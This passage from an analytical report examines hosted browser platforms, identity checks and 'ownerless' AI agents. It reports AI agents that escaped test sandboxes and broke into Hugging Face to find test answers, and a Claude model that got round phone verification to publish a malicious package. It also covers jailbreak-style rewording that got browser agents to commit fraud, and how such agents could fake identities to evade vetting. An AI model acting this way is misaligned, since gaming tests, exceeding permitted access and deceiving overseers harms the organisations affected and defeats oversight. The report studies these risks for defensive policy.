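OpenAI has this combined control only inside its own products. On March 11, 2025, it began offering Operator's model to selected developers through its API. The developer's program sends the model a screenshot, the model returns an action such as a click, and the program carries it out in any browser the developer chooses, including a hosted one from Browserbase or Steel.

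OpenAI then still sees the screenshots and instructions, and it can refuse a request or cancel the developer's key. The browser platform sees the web traffic and can end the session. Neither sees everything, and a website that receives a signed request learns the browser platform's name but not OpenAI's. The system card's section on the API warned that developers could rewrite the model's standing instructions, which makes its refusals easier to defeat, and that the API could allow spam or fraud on a larger scale. OpenAI responded by monitoring more for suspicious patterns of use.

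Operator and its API version can also end up with different safeguards. In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3, but left the API version on the older GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2025).

Many developers build products for other people, so the person giving the orders is one step further from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers send a hashed identifier for each user, so that OpenAI can recognise a repeat offender without learning who they are. Without the identifier, OpenAI may have to either tolerate one bad user or cut off the developer's whole product. Websites face the same choice with a hosted browser platform.

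An ownerless agent that lost its OpenAI key could also switch to another company's model and keep the same browser. If it ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a rented machine, no model provider could refuse it. The browser platform would then have to judge the agent by its commands alone.

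## Providers that check who their customers are

Browserbase, OpenAI and the sellers that accept crypto wallets mostly check who their customers are only after they have started using the service, if at all. Scrapfly, which sells web scraping (the automated copying of data from websites), says it reviews every customer before fully activating an account. A hosted browser platform would need a similar review to keep ownerless agents out at sign-up.

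### Scrapfly's review

Scrapfly's *Know Your Customer* describes three stages. At registration, applicants give their company's name, address and line of business, a phone number and an email address. They also explain what they plan to scrape and what experience they have.

At validation, Scrapfly's software compares these details with company records, the reputation of the applicant's network address, the email domain and signals from the payment. Its compliance team then reviews the intended use against the company's acceptable-use policy and the public stance of the sites the applicant wants to scrape. Staff also look for signs of fraud, password testing or mass account creation before they accept, restrict or decline the applicant.

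The third stage, monitoring, lasts as long as the customer uses the service. If something looks suspicious, Scrapfly can ask for a fuller explanation, slow requests to the affected site, block that site for the customer's account, or suspend the account.

Scrapfly promises to slow or pause scraping when a site complains or shows signs of strain, without waiting for a formal takedown request. It can also block a site for one customer, whereas Browserbase reportedly disabled LinkedIn for everybody. Scrapfly's milder responses are useful because a company that can only penalize customers by closing their accounts will hesitate to do that to a paying customer over one ambiguous complaint.

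An ownerless agent would face a different problem at each step, depending on how it lost its owner or whether it ever had one.

| Step | An agent applying for itself | An agent whose owner has left |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Needs a company to name and a phone number and email address that work | The owner gave true details |
| Validation | Needs company records and a payment that fit the application | The owner's company was real |
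| Review of intended use | Needs a believable business purpose | The purpose was real |
| Monitoring | Must keep to that purpose and answer any questions | Still does what the owner described |

The business purpose is probably the easiest thing to fake, since a language model can write a convincing one. The company is harder to fake because an agent would have to pose as an existing business or find a person willing to front for it. Scrapfly says it confirms that the entity behind a sign-up is "real and reachable", but doesn't explain how. Finding the company in business records would show only that it exists, while calling its listed number might show whether anyone there had applied.

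The review is much less useful for catching abandoned agents, because it happens while the owner is still around. Scrapfly may reassess any customer at any time, but it sets no schedule. If nobody answered its questions, that could expose an abandoned agent, but Scrapfly asks them in response to suspicious activity, and the agent may never do anything suspicious.

Scrapfly applies some restrictions to every account, regardless of the customer's identity. It blocks government portals, banking services and security scanning without consent, and says customers cannot opt in. An agent with a perfect false identity would therefore face the same blocks.

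Scrapfly can refuse anyone it considers unsuitable at its "sole discretion", and it gives extra scrutiny to "grey-zone" uses, a term it doesn't define. This discretion helps against ownerless agents, because Scrapfly can turn one away on a suspicion it can't prove. It also makes the policy hard for outsiders to assess, and a rejected applicant may never learn why.

The company says it declines roughly 30% of sign-up inquiries every year. It also says, on the same page, that most sign-ups activate within minutes, which is hard to reconcile with a careful manual review of each one. Perhaps software approves the simple cases and staff review the rest, or staff review some customers after activation. Either way, staff might never review an ownerless agent's application if it looks ordinary and plausible.

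### Amazon's AgentCore Browser

AWS rents out its AgentCore Browser through ordinary cloud accounts. Cloud companies told the US Commerce Department in 2021 that the details they collect from new customers vary, but that they normally require an email address and a payment method, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). AWS has long asked for both, along with a phone number, which is slightly more than Browserbase asks of a customer on a $20 plan and much less than Scrapfly asks.

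AWS makes it easier than Browserbase does for customers to get their agents recognized by websites. Browserbase reserves its Verified browser mainly for customers who negotiate a contract, while an AgentCore customer can turn on Web Bot Auth with one setting when creating a browser. AWS's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* explains that AWS then issues the credentials and registers the key directory with Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN. It mentions no prior review of the customer's purpose. The bot-protection company DataDome also verifies AgentCore's signatures. The setting is off by default, so some AgentCore sessions reach sites unsigned.

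AWS shows more concern for website owners than for its customers' identities. It criticises other providers for solving CAPTCHAs with software, which it calls "bypassing controls that domain owners intended for their content". AWS says a site can block all bots, allow every verified bot, or allow only particular bots to do particular things. In its example of the third option, a supplier lets a financial company's agents make 100 requests a minute, forbids them to create accounts, and blocks all other signed agents.

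A rule like that needs customer-specific keys, which Amazon planned for AgentCore but doesn't appear to have announced since. DataDome published an example request that names AgentCore and a key directory at an Amazon address in Virginia, but no customer.

DataDome warns that a verified agent could still hoard a shop's stock, copy its data or test stolen passwords. It sells a product for this problem, as does HUMAN Security, whose software lets a site decide which actions a trusted agent may take.

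AWS is better placed than most platforms to trace a complaint. A customer who creates a signed browser has to name a role (a set of permissions) in an AWS account, so AWS should be able to trace a session to the account that started it. AWS has a public form for reporting abuse on its network, and it generally forwards reports to the account holder and asks for a response. If the agent is ownerless, the report goes to an inbox that nobody reads or that only the agent reads. A failure to respond would at least count against the account, but a polite reply from the agent saying the problem was fixed might satisfy AWS for some time.

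AWS's sample program runs its agent on one of Anthropic's Claude models, supplied through Amazon's Bedrock service. If AWS closed the account, a customer who had followed that example and also rented servers from AWS would lose the model, the browser and the servers together.

### The proposed US identity rule

On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is rented computing power, storage and networking, to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The bureau argued that foreign hackers rent American servers briefly, often through resellers who may not record their customers' identities, and move to new ones before investigators catch up.

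Each provider would have had to write and follow a Customer Identification Program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have obtained:

- the customer's name and address
- the source of payment, which could be a crypto wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the network addresses from which the customer managed the account.

The provider could then check identity with documents or by other means, as long as it formed a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer was. For a company, it would also have had to identify anyone who substantially controlled the business or owned at least 25% of it. Its program would have had to specify when it would refuse, restrict or close an account if it couldn't verify the customer. The bureau decided against requiring national identity numbers, which it considered unduly burdensome.

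The proposal went further than any of the platforms on abandoned agents, because it required providers to verify periodically that a customer's information was accurate. A provider that checked carefully would eventually discover that a start-up had dissolved or that nobody at a company remembered its agent.

But the duty to verify covered only foreign customers. The rule would no longer apply to an account once the provider had used reasonable diligence to establish that the customer and its owners were American. The bureau counted anyone located in the United States as American for this purpose, so an agent abandoned by a start-up in California would have been exempt. An agent with no owner has no nationality, and it would have had a reason to claim to be American.

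Providers could also have avoided the identity checks by running an approved programme to deter abuse, which would have required them to look for "red flags" such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity, and complaints from victims or the police. Such a programme is a reasonable substitute for identity checks against ordinary cybercrime, where the harm is what matters, but a poor one for ownerless agents that do harmless work, because they would raise few flags and the provider would no longer be checking who they were.

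The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have finalised the rule. The AGORA database of AI policies still lists it as proposed, in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The latest step that Digital Policy Alert records is the close of public comments on April 29, 2024. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the rule in January 2025.

The department has since concentrated on advanced chips. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) required overseas data centres to investigate who owns their customers, so that companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries cannot rent large amounts of American computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives a threshold equivalent to roughly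 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is far more computing power than a customer gets by renting a browser.

### Would a hosted browser have counted?

The 2024 proposal does not appear to mention hosted browsers, so whether it covers them depends on its definition of an IaaS product. To qualify, a product had to provide processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources, and let the customer run software that was "not predefined".

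A hosted browser clearly provides processing. The bureau also intended a broad reading that included free trials, proxy services, and services in which the provider manages part of the system.

The second requirement is harder to meet, because a customer who sends clicks to the platform's preinstalled copy of Chrome is arguably running predefined software. Some companies had asked the department for a narrow definition that would exclude finished online software, and a bare browser seems similar to such software.

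But most platforms now sell more than a bare browser. Kernel lets customers load extensions they have built. Browserbase hosts customers' programs and provides proxies. AWS would have been covered anyway because it rents out servers, and it would presumably have run the same checks on every account, whatever the customer bought. ChatGPT's Cloud browser probably would not have been covered, because a subscriber types a request and doesn't install anything.

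If browser sessions had counted as IaaS, the rule would have required Browserbase to find out whether each buyer was American. That would have been difficult when selling to anonymous wallets, because a wallet address cannot establish this. A US company that resold sessions would also have needed its own identification program, because the bureau treated American resellers as providers.

### Where a refused customer can go

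A customer refused by one provider may easily find another. Anchor invites developers to start a free session and says it signs their traffic by default. An agent that Scrapfly or Browserbase's sales team had turned away could try Anchor and, if accepted, reach websites with a recognised signature.

| Where the refused agent goes | Recognition by bot protection | Who can see what it does |
|---|---|---|
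| Another recognised platform | Kept | The new platform |
| A platform where it signs with its own key | Only what it earns itself | The new platform |
| Chromium on a rented server | Lost at first | Mainly the sites it visits |

Kernel offers the arrangement in the second row, letting customers sign requests with their own keys and register those keys with Cloudflare. A customer that does this can't hide among Kernel's other customers. But it would lose less if Kernel refused to serve it, because it could use the same key and web domain with another provider or on its own server.

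No browser platform can stop a customer from running Chromium on a rented server instead. A small server usually costs less than the $86.40 that Browserbase charges for a month of continuous browsing paid from a wallet. The customer has to install updates, restart crashed browsers and arrange its own logs, and it loses the recognition that websites give the platform's browsers. The browser can still fill in forms, use logins the agent already has, and make payments.

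A capable AI agent can do that maintenance itself at any hour, so the inconvenience deters an ownerless agent less than it deters a small company.

Losing recognition matters most when the agent needs one particular website. Suppose, with invented figures, that a recognised browser gets through at 90% of sites and an unrecognised one at 60%. For an agent that must use a certain bank's site, losing recognition cuts its chance from 90% to 60%. But if it only needs an email address, and any of five providers would do, an unrecognised browser still has about a 99% chance of getting through to at least one, assuming the five decide independently. Even if it got through at only 30% of sites, that chance would be 83%. The true figures would be lower, because many sites rely on the same few bot-protection companies and so don't decide independently. But an agent looking for basic resources can usually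 choose among several sellers, so refusal by a browser platform may barely slow it down.

Strict vetting could also leave fewer people able to notice what ownerless agents do, if it pushes them from browser platforms to companies that rent out servers. A browser platform can see the pages an agent opens, while a server company normally sees only encrypted traffic. The server company may still ask for an email address and a payment card, which would give it some identifying information.

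### The costs of checking everyone

Identity checks make it harder to return after a ban, and they force an ownerless agent to tell lies that the provider might catch.

Sceptics doubt that the checks stop the people they most need to stop. The technology think tank ITIF made this argument in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), citing Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that used valid accounts and went undiscovered for a long time. ITIF also feared that identity paperwork would take staff away from finding malicious activity. The objection is strong against a rule aimed at foreign intelligence services, but weaker for ownerless agents, many of which would be abandoned or improvised and would have far fewer resources than a government for creating false identities.

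The privacy objection is more serious. *U.S. "Know Your Customer" Proposal*, an article discussed on the Privacy Guides forum, warned that the Commerce Department's rule would end anonymous cloud use. Some of that use is legitimate. A journalist investigating a company may want to look at its website without revealing their identity, and a dissident may not want any American company to hold a copy of their passport.

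Checking customers' identities is riskier for hosted browsers because the platform may already hold recordings of every page and keystroke. Once those recordings are linked to a verified name, a thief, a hostile government or a curious employee could exploit them. The bureau proposed limits on who could see customers' identity records, but it also wanted providers to keep them for at least two years after an account was closed or last used. A platform could reduce the danger by having an outside company check identities and keep the documents. It could also delete recordings sooner, although it would then have less evidence when a site complained.

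Some small developers would lose access, because Scrapfly asks for a company name and address, which a student or hobbyist may not have. A strict review can also turn away many other customers for each ownerless agent it catches. Scrapfly refuses about 300 of every 1,000 inquiries. If one of those 1,000 came from an ownerless agent and Scrapfly caught it, the other 299 refusals would fall on people and companies with owners. Many of them presumably wanted to do something the policy forbids, so not all of those refusals are mistakes.

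Checking customers' identities would also burden small providers. The bureau estimated that a provider would need about 274 hours, or roughly seven weeks of one employee's time, to set up an identification program, and another 91 hours a year to keep it up to date. Browserbase could have managed that even when it had 20 employees. Losing customers to a competitor that didn't check identities would probably have hurt it more. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) noted that most of the trade body's members are small or medium-sized businesses. The bureau nevertheless rejected an exemption for small providers, because malicious actors could use any that were left unregulated. That reasoning is hard to dispute, since these actors can switch providers, but it also means that a rule has to burden nearly every provider to work at all.

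A platform could avoid much of the burden of customer checks by matching them to what each customer wants to do. Someone who only reads public pages in an unrecognised browser could reasonably remain anonymous. A customer who wants to use a recognised browser to log in, open accounts or spend money is asking sites to rely on the platform's reputation, so the platform can fairly ask for that customer's name and purpose.

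The platform should check again after sign-up. Once a year, it could phone whoever opened the account and pause the browser if nobody can confirm that the agent is still wanted. This would take an honest customer a few minutes and would probably catch more abandoned agents than any amount of paperwork at the start.

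## Evidence of misuse from tests, traffic studies and incidents

Whether stricter customer checks are worthwhile depends on how much misuse they would prevent. There is plenty of evidence that AI agents will do harmful things on websites and that sites often fail to recognise them. There is much less evidence about browsers rented from a platform, and no known case involves an ownerless agent.

### hCaptcha's test of five agents

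In October 2025, hCaptcha, a company that sells CAPTCHAs and bot detection, tested how five AI products responded to requests for common kinds of abuse. Its report, *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025), describes 20 scenarios, including opening multiple accounts, testing lists of card numbers, guessing coupon codes and impersonating a customer to a support desk.

The testers first made each request in plain English. If the agent refused, they reworded the request and, if necessary, tried a very basic trick such as encoding the text. According to Wolffarth (2025) in *Browser Agents Are Racing Ahead. Their Safety Isn't*, they recorded whether the agent refused, whether it still refused after the rewording, and whether it completed the task. hCaptcha excluded scenarios that did not apply to a product, so the number of cases varies by product.

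| Product | Cases | Completed | Partly completed | Refused | Gave in after one retry | Gave in after several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 19 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Computer Use | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini Computer Use | 16 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Manus | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perplexity Comet | 18 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| All five | 89 | 81 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 5 |

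The agents completed 91% of the cases, and only two refusals held. Both came from Comet, and one was a refusal to plant a login cookie in the browser. But when a tester asked Comet to find hidden data, it attacked the site's database without being told to.

Agents that failed usually lacked a tool. Atlas could not plant cookies or open the browser's developer tools, and Gemini tried to plant a cookie but couldn't. hCaptcha counts 16 such missing features, but the figure is hard to interpret because seven of them were missing from Claude and Manus, which completed every case. A rented browser would remove some of these limits, since the platforms let customers control Chrome through its developer commands.

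hCaptcha has a commercial interest in alarming results, and its report ends by recommending its own product. It doesn't say how often it ran each case or on what websites. Some of the requests were also ambiguous. An agent that resets a friend's password after the user claims to have permission may be helping a thief or a friend, and it has no way to check. Testing a list of card numbers is much harder to excuse.

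The results are for products as they were in October 2025, and the companies have since released several generations of models. No one appears to have published a repeat of the test on newer models. In February, hCaptcha (2026) reported active fraud campaigns that were "likely" using Comet, but gave no new refusal figures. Comet runs on the user's own computer, so those campaigns would not have involved a hosted browser platform.

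### Why a model's refusals protect a platform so little

Even if every product hCaptcha tested had since become much stricter, that would do little to prevent misuse of Browserbase or Steel, because their customers choose their own models.

Suppose each available model refuses a certain harmful job 90% of the time, independently of the others. A customer who tries five models has a 41% chance of finding one that will do it, and one who tries ten has a 65% chance. After finding one, the customer can use it for thousands of sessions. Real models probably refuse many of the same things, which lowers these figures, but an open-weight model retrained to comply raises them again.

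Some abuse doesn't require a model. An ordinary script can enter card numbers into the same form all day, and the platform's browser will carry out its commands as it would an agent's.

Refusals are even less relevant to an ownerless agent doing harmless work. Training a model to refuse fraud does not train it to refuse requests to read a web page or rent another hour of browser time.

### What websites can detect

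A site has to recognise automated visitors before it can complain to the platform they came from. In September 2026, the bot-protection company Centinel ran eight scraping and automation tools, including Browserbase and Kernel, against its own product and several competitors'. Centinel's product detected all eight. Cloudflare's detected three, including Kernel but not Browserbase. DataDome's detected five (Jahn, 2026, *Centinel vs. DataDome*), HUMAN's detected two (Jahn, 2026, *Centinel vs. HUMAN Security*), and Fastly's detected none.

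Centinel sells the product that won, and it doesn't report the number of visits or the settings of the competing products. Jahn's two comparisons are dated September 1, so the September test could have lasted at most a day, unless he updated them later.

It is also unclear what kind of Browserbase session Centinel used. Cloudflare recognises Browserbase's Verified browsers, so Centinel either used an ordinary session or used a Verified one that Cloudflare recognised and let in, and counted that as a miss. If the session was ordinary, an agent on a $20 plan may not need Browserbase's reputation to get into sites that use Cloudflare, because it can pass as a person.

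Detecting a hosted browser is weak evidence of misuse. Jahn points out in *What is Browserbase?* that a site cannot infer intent from the visitor's browser product, and advises site owners to look at which pages and forms the session reaches.

Two academic studies documented their methods better. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues built nine protected test websites and sent six AI agents to them between January and May. The defences ranged from a robots.txt file to CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools. An agent succeeded if it got past a site's defences and submitted a short form containing a code from the live page. Some agents got past every defence. But the researchers could tell all six agents from human visitors and from one another by combining network, request and browser details. An agent's attempts to disguise itself often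 made it easier to spot.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents with 56 students on a mock website where they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Each agent made 1,000 attempts. Software trained on typing, scrolling and mouse movements detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare detected one. Browser fingerprints helped less when several agents shared one, which is common on hosted platforms.

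Both studies gave agents harmless tasks and included agents that run on a user's own computer. The studies measure how easily a site can recognise an agent, and cannot show how many people misuse hosted browsers.

An agent's behaviour also identifies its software but not its owner, so it cannot show whether the agent has been abandoned. A platform could still use behaviour to look for stolen keys, since an account that has always run one agent might suddenly show the typing patterns of another.

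The security company cside reported that 81 of its 100 test attempts got past existing detection tools. cside used AI agents in disguised browsers to test two detection products, according to CISO Platform's *cside Research Reveals AI Agent Attackers Use Stealth Browsers*, an article by a marketing consultant. With only two products tested, the 81% could depend heavily on how cside configured them. The article also cites a survey of 48 security professionals, of whom 37% (about 18 people) had adopted defences specifically against agents.

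cside's findings probably don't apply to hosted platforms. cside's *The Future of Web Security Depends on the Browser* (2026) refers to "locally hosted stealth browsers", which attackers run themselves. In its advice on fake accounts, cside treats Browserbase as an easier case, because its bots have signatures that a site can verify. cside also sells agent detection, so it benefits from the impression that older tools fail.

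Cloudflare's figures from real traffic are much larger. Lee's *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* reports an average of 6.9 billion suspicious login attempts a day over one week. It doesn't separate hosted browsers from other sources, but Browserbase's size gives a rough limit on their share. Browserbase ran about 1.2 million sessions a day in March 2026. If every session had made 100 suspicious login attempts, that would be less than 2% of Cloudflare's total. Most password attacks must therefore come from elsewhere, though a small share of that traffic could still do serious harm.

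Lee also explains that Cloudflare computes its Hashed User ID from the username a visitor enters at a site. The ID therefore doesn't show which Browserbase or OpenAI customer was using the account, and the customer can return under another username.

### Fraud traced to a platform's customer

No hosted-browser company appears to have published a case in which it traced fraud to a customer and banned them. The closest is Browserbase's reported LinkedIn block, which suggests that some misuse occurred, but there is no public account of the customers responsible.

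In February, Krebs on Security (2026) described criminals using remote browsers for phishing. Their service, Starkiller, starts a copy of Chrome on a server, loads the real login page of a company such as Microsoft, and relays what the victim enters. The criminals run these browsers themselves, so no browser platform could have refused them.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence of how much fraud there is, because a case becomes public only if somebody notices the abuse, traces it to a customer and publishes it. To use invented figures, if platforms notice 20% of serious cases, trace half of those and publish 5% of the ones they trace, each case has a 0.5% chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public would be 61% if there had been 100 serious cases, and below 1% if there had been 1,000. Under these assumptions, the lack of public cases is good evidence against thousands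 of serious cases but hardly any evidence against a hundred.

Platforms also have a commercial reason not to disclose fraud committed through their browsers, because they ask websites to trust those browsers.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented cases of agents doing things nobody asked for come from AI companies' own security tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The models ran in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to have no open route to the internet. On July 8, agents found a flaw in the service that supplied the sandboxes with software and used it to escape.

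The agents that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, were mostly trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they were looking for the answers and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. They used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, along with other security flaws, to run their own code on 41 of the company's servers between July 11 and 13.

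A hosted browser played a minor part. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had a website screenshot service open a page that fetched information for them, then read the results in the image it returned. In one instance they obtained cloud storage credentials this way. OpenAI doesn't name the service or say the agents rented a browser from any of the platforms covered here.

Even so, the episode weakens the case for selling anonymous customers a less capable product, as Steel now does. A screenshot service was enough to relay information, though a screenshot seems much safer than a full browser session. A platform that sells screenshots would have to restrict what a page can do while it is open in the platform's browser.

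The agents were not ownerless in the sense used here, although OpenAI described "dangerous actions that no human directed". They ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense, and the company could stop them, whereas an ownerless agent would have no company behind it to do so. OpenAI began shutting down the tests after an alarm on July 19, and on July 25 it stopped all use of the research model that had done most of the damage.

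Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected, and did not realise until July 20 that its own agents were probably the attackers. Until then, nobody was taking responsibility for them. A browser platform would have the same difficulty identifying who is responsible for an agent whose owner doesn't know what it is doing.

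Checking customers' identities at sign-up would not have helped much, because the agents used accounts that real people had opened. They also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the public, and sent traffic through it. Monitoring had detected some of their earlier activity. On June 27, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents probing its internal network. Staff traced this to the same type of test but decided they didn't need to stop it. The staff of a platform that records every session could make the same mistake.

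### Anthropic's agents and the phone number

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. The models mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise.

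Anthropic doesn't mention a hosted browser in any of these incidents, but one shows how an agent dealt with sign-up checks. Claude Mythos 5 was trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It couldn't find a free phone number, and its several attempts to get money for one failed. It then found another free email provider that didn't block it, opened the PyPI account and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it about an hour later.

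The first phone check blocked the agent, but the agent then moved to a provider that was easier to use. The same email address would have been enough for a free Browserbase account, but the agent had no money for a paid plan or a session bought from a crypto wallet. Even a price of a few cents can therefore stop an agent that starts with no money.

These agents also had an owner. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and contacted the organisations affected.

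Around the same time, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused an unreleased model after it left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In August, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) described two more escapes by OpenAI models and an agent that faked identities to plant malware, which the UK government's AI safety institute had reported. An agent that can invent identities is a direct problem for any platform that relies on what applicants say about themselves.

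The European Union may open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December and could fine them up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). If an agent had no owner, the EU would have no company to fine.

### Whether an ownerless agent has rented a browser

There is no known documented case of an ownerless agent renting a hosted browser. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the platforms don't appear to publish any checks for such agents and websites have no reason to report an agent doing ordinary work.

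It would not be technically difficult for an ownerless agent to get a hosted browser. Besides the sales to crypto wallets, Browser Use has launched a sign-up process meant for agents. Its *Prove You Are a Robot* describes a reverse CAPTCHA, a maths problem in scrambled text that a language model can read easily but a person would find impractical. An agent that solves it receives an API key and free access. If an ownerless agent had signed up this way, Browser Use would probably have no reason to distinguish it from the others.

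The Anthropic incidents show how easily a break-in by an agent can go unnoticed. The earliest happened in April, and Anthropic discovered it in July only because it went back through its records. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations involved when it published its findings, and neither had detected the break-in. If companies can miss an agent that is attacking them, a browser platform could also miss one that pays its bill and fills in forms.

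A platform could find out more at little cost by running the phone check suggested earlier on 300 randomly chosen active accounts. If all 300 customers confirmed that they still wanted their agent to run, probably fewer than 1% of active accounts would be running abandoned agents. On a platform with 20,000 active accounts, that could still mean up to 200 accounts. The calls would not expose a person acting as a front, because that person would also say yes.

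## How bulk email services handle customers who share a reputation

Hosted browsers are too new to have much of a public record of abuse, but companies that send bulk email have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A shop sending a newsletter to 50,000 people usually hires an email service provider such as SendGrid, Mailchimp or Brevo, which sends messages for thousands of customers from its own servers. Mailbox providers such as Google, Microsoft and Yahoo decide what reaches the inbox, based partly on the reputation of the network address that sent it.

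### Shared and dedicated addresses

A customer can send from a dedicated address, which nobody else uses, or from a pool of addresses shared with other customers. *Sender Best Common Practices* (2026), from the industry body Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), describes the trade-off. Sharing is cheaper, and the combined traffic gives the steady volume that mailbox providers prefer. It also dilutes the effect of any one sender's mistakes, but a bad enough sender can "poison" the pool for everyone.

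Dilution helps a shop that mails an outdated list once, but it also helps a spammer, who can hide among honest senders as the abusive customer in the first section hid among a million honest sessions.

SendGrid puts customers on its cheaper plans in shared pools of IP addresses and gives Pro and Premier customers dedicated ones. SendGrid's *What to do if my Email Messages are Blocked* tells customers in shared pools that blocklists are "a natural part" of sending this way. Twilio, which owns SendGrid, says it can't move these customers to another pool when an address in their pool is blocklisted.

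M3AAWG suggests dedicated IP addresses for customers whose mail is unusually good and for those whose mail is poor or unknown, to protect better senders from worse or unknown ones. Browserbase does something like the first by reserving its Verified browser mainly for customers who negotiate a contract. But it also gives that browser to holders of anonymous wallets with a World ID proof, whom an email company might keep separate as unknown customers.

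### The hacked SendGrid accounts

Krebs on Security (2020) reported in August 2020 that criminals were sending large amounts of phishing and malware through hacked SendGrid accounts. They got in mostly by trying passwords that customers had reused on other websites. One seller, known as Kromatix, was offering more than 400 accounts and charged $15 for one that could send 40,000 emails a month and $400 for one that could send 10 million. If used fully for one month, the small account cost about 38 cents per thousand emails and the large one 4 cents.

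Kromatix advertised that SendGrid's servers "maintain a very good reputation", so buyers were paying for SendGrid's reputation as well as the capacity to send email. The messages carried valid digital signatures because SendGrid had sent them, and many organisations let SendGrid's mail skip their spam filters. SendGrid also rewrote the links in each message to count clicks, which hid where the links led.

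Receivers could either block SendGrid or accept its mail, the same choice a website has when it can identify only the platform. In comments under the Krebs on Security article, one administrator reported blocking SendGrid for years without a complaint from staff. Another had blocked it but had to unblock it because so many companies used it. The blocklist operator Spamhaus began listing some of SendGrid's addresses in mid-August, and a customer whose account had not been hacked said only half of its mail was now getting through.

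Some honest customers left. In November 2020, Alex Suzuki announced a move from SendGrid to its competitor Mailgun in a programmers' discussion, *sendgrid email delivery drop due to spamhaus listing*, and wrote that SendGrid had described the blocks as the nature of shared pools.

Departures like this make a pool worse, because the spammers have no reason to leave. In the first section's example, the platform's abusive share was 0.70% and the site's threshold for blocking it was 0.99%. If 30% of the honest sessions moved to a competitor, the abusive share would rise to just over 0.99%, and the site should block the platform even though the amount of abuse had not changed.

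Most SendGrid messages carried a customer number in the return address, the hidden address that receives undeliverable mail. On August 21, *Service Provider DNSBLs* (2020), from the anti-spam company invaluement, introduced a free list of abusive customers' numbers and domains. Receivers could use it to refuse mail from those customers without blocking SendGrid's other customers.

The list was short, but it stayed useful because abusive accounts tended to keep sending under the same account number for days or weeks. That delay also suggests that SendGrid was slow to close them. Rob McEwen, who runs invaluement, thought large providers had come to consider themselves too big to block, and he wanted the list to cost them money. He didn't need SendGrid's help because the messages already contained the account number. A spammer could evade the list by switching to another hacked account, but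 had to buy a new one each time.

### What Twilio changed, and what attackers did next

Twilio told Krebs on Security that it was working towards requiring two-factor authentication. Neil Schwartzman of the anti-spam group CAUCE called this long overdue, since Twilio had bought Authy in 2015 and Authy makes a two-factor product.

The requirement took effect on free plans that November, according to Twilio's *API Key and 2FA Requirements Enforced for Free Users* (2020). Twilio began applying it to paid plans in December and, according to its *API Key and 2FA Requirements Enforced for Paid Users* (2021), extended it to all of them in March. Customers' programs also had to send mail with an API key instead of a username and password. A password stolen from another website was therefore no longer enough to log in or send mail.

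McEwen (2021) wrote in September that SendGrid had "vastly improved and/or the spammers went elsewhere", and thought both were likely. He attributed much of the change to his own list, but Twilio had made two-factor authentication compulsory in the same period, so the two effects are hard to separate.

At least one group of attackers switched services when researchers and SendGrid began closing the hacked SendGrid accounts it was using. SecurityWeek described the group's phishing campaign, which sent many of its messages from those accounts and had captured an estimated 400,000 or more Microsoft email logins. Closing the accounts worked at SendGrid, but the attackers had a substitute, which is the weakness in the fourth condition for a chokepoint.

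Other attackers learned to get past two-factor authentication. By 2024, they were using hacked SendGrid accounts to phish SendGrid's own customers, which gave them more accounts to send from. *SendGrid isn't emailing you about ICE or BLM. It's a phishing attack* (Benenson, 2026) describes a message claiming that SendGrid would add a "Support ICE" button, referring to the US immigration agency, to every customer's emails. Anyone who clicked to opt out reached a fake login page that tested their password against SendGrid's real system and captured their two-factor code. The changelog of Twilio, SendGrid's owner, contradicts Benenson's claim that the company has been slow to introduce two-factor authentication. Two-factor authentication doesn't prevent this attack, because customers can be tricked into handing over a code as easily as a password.

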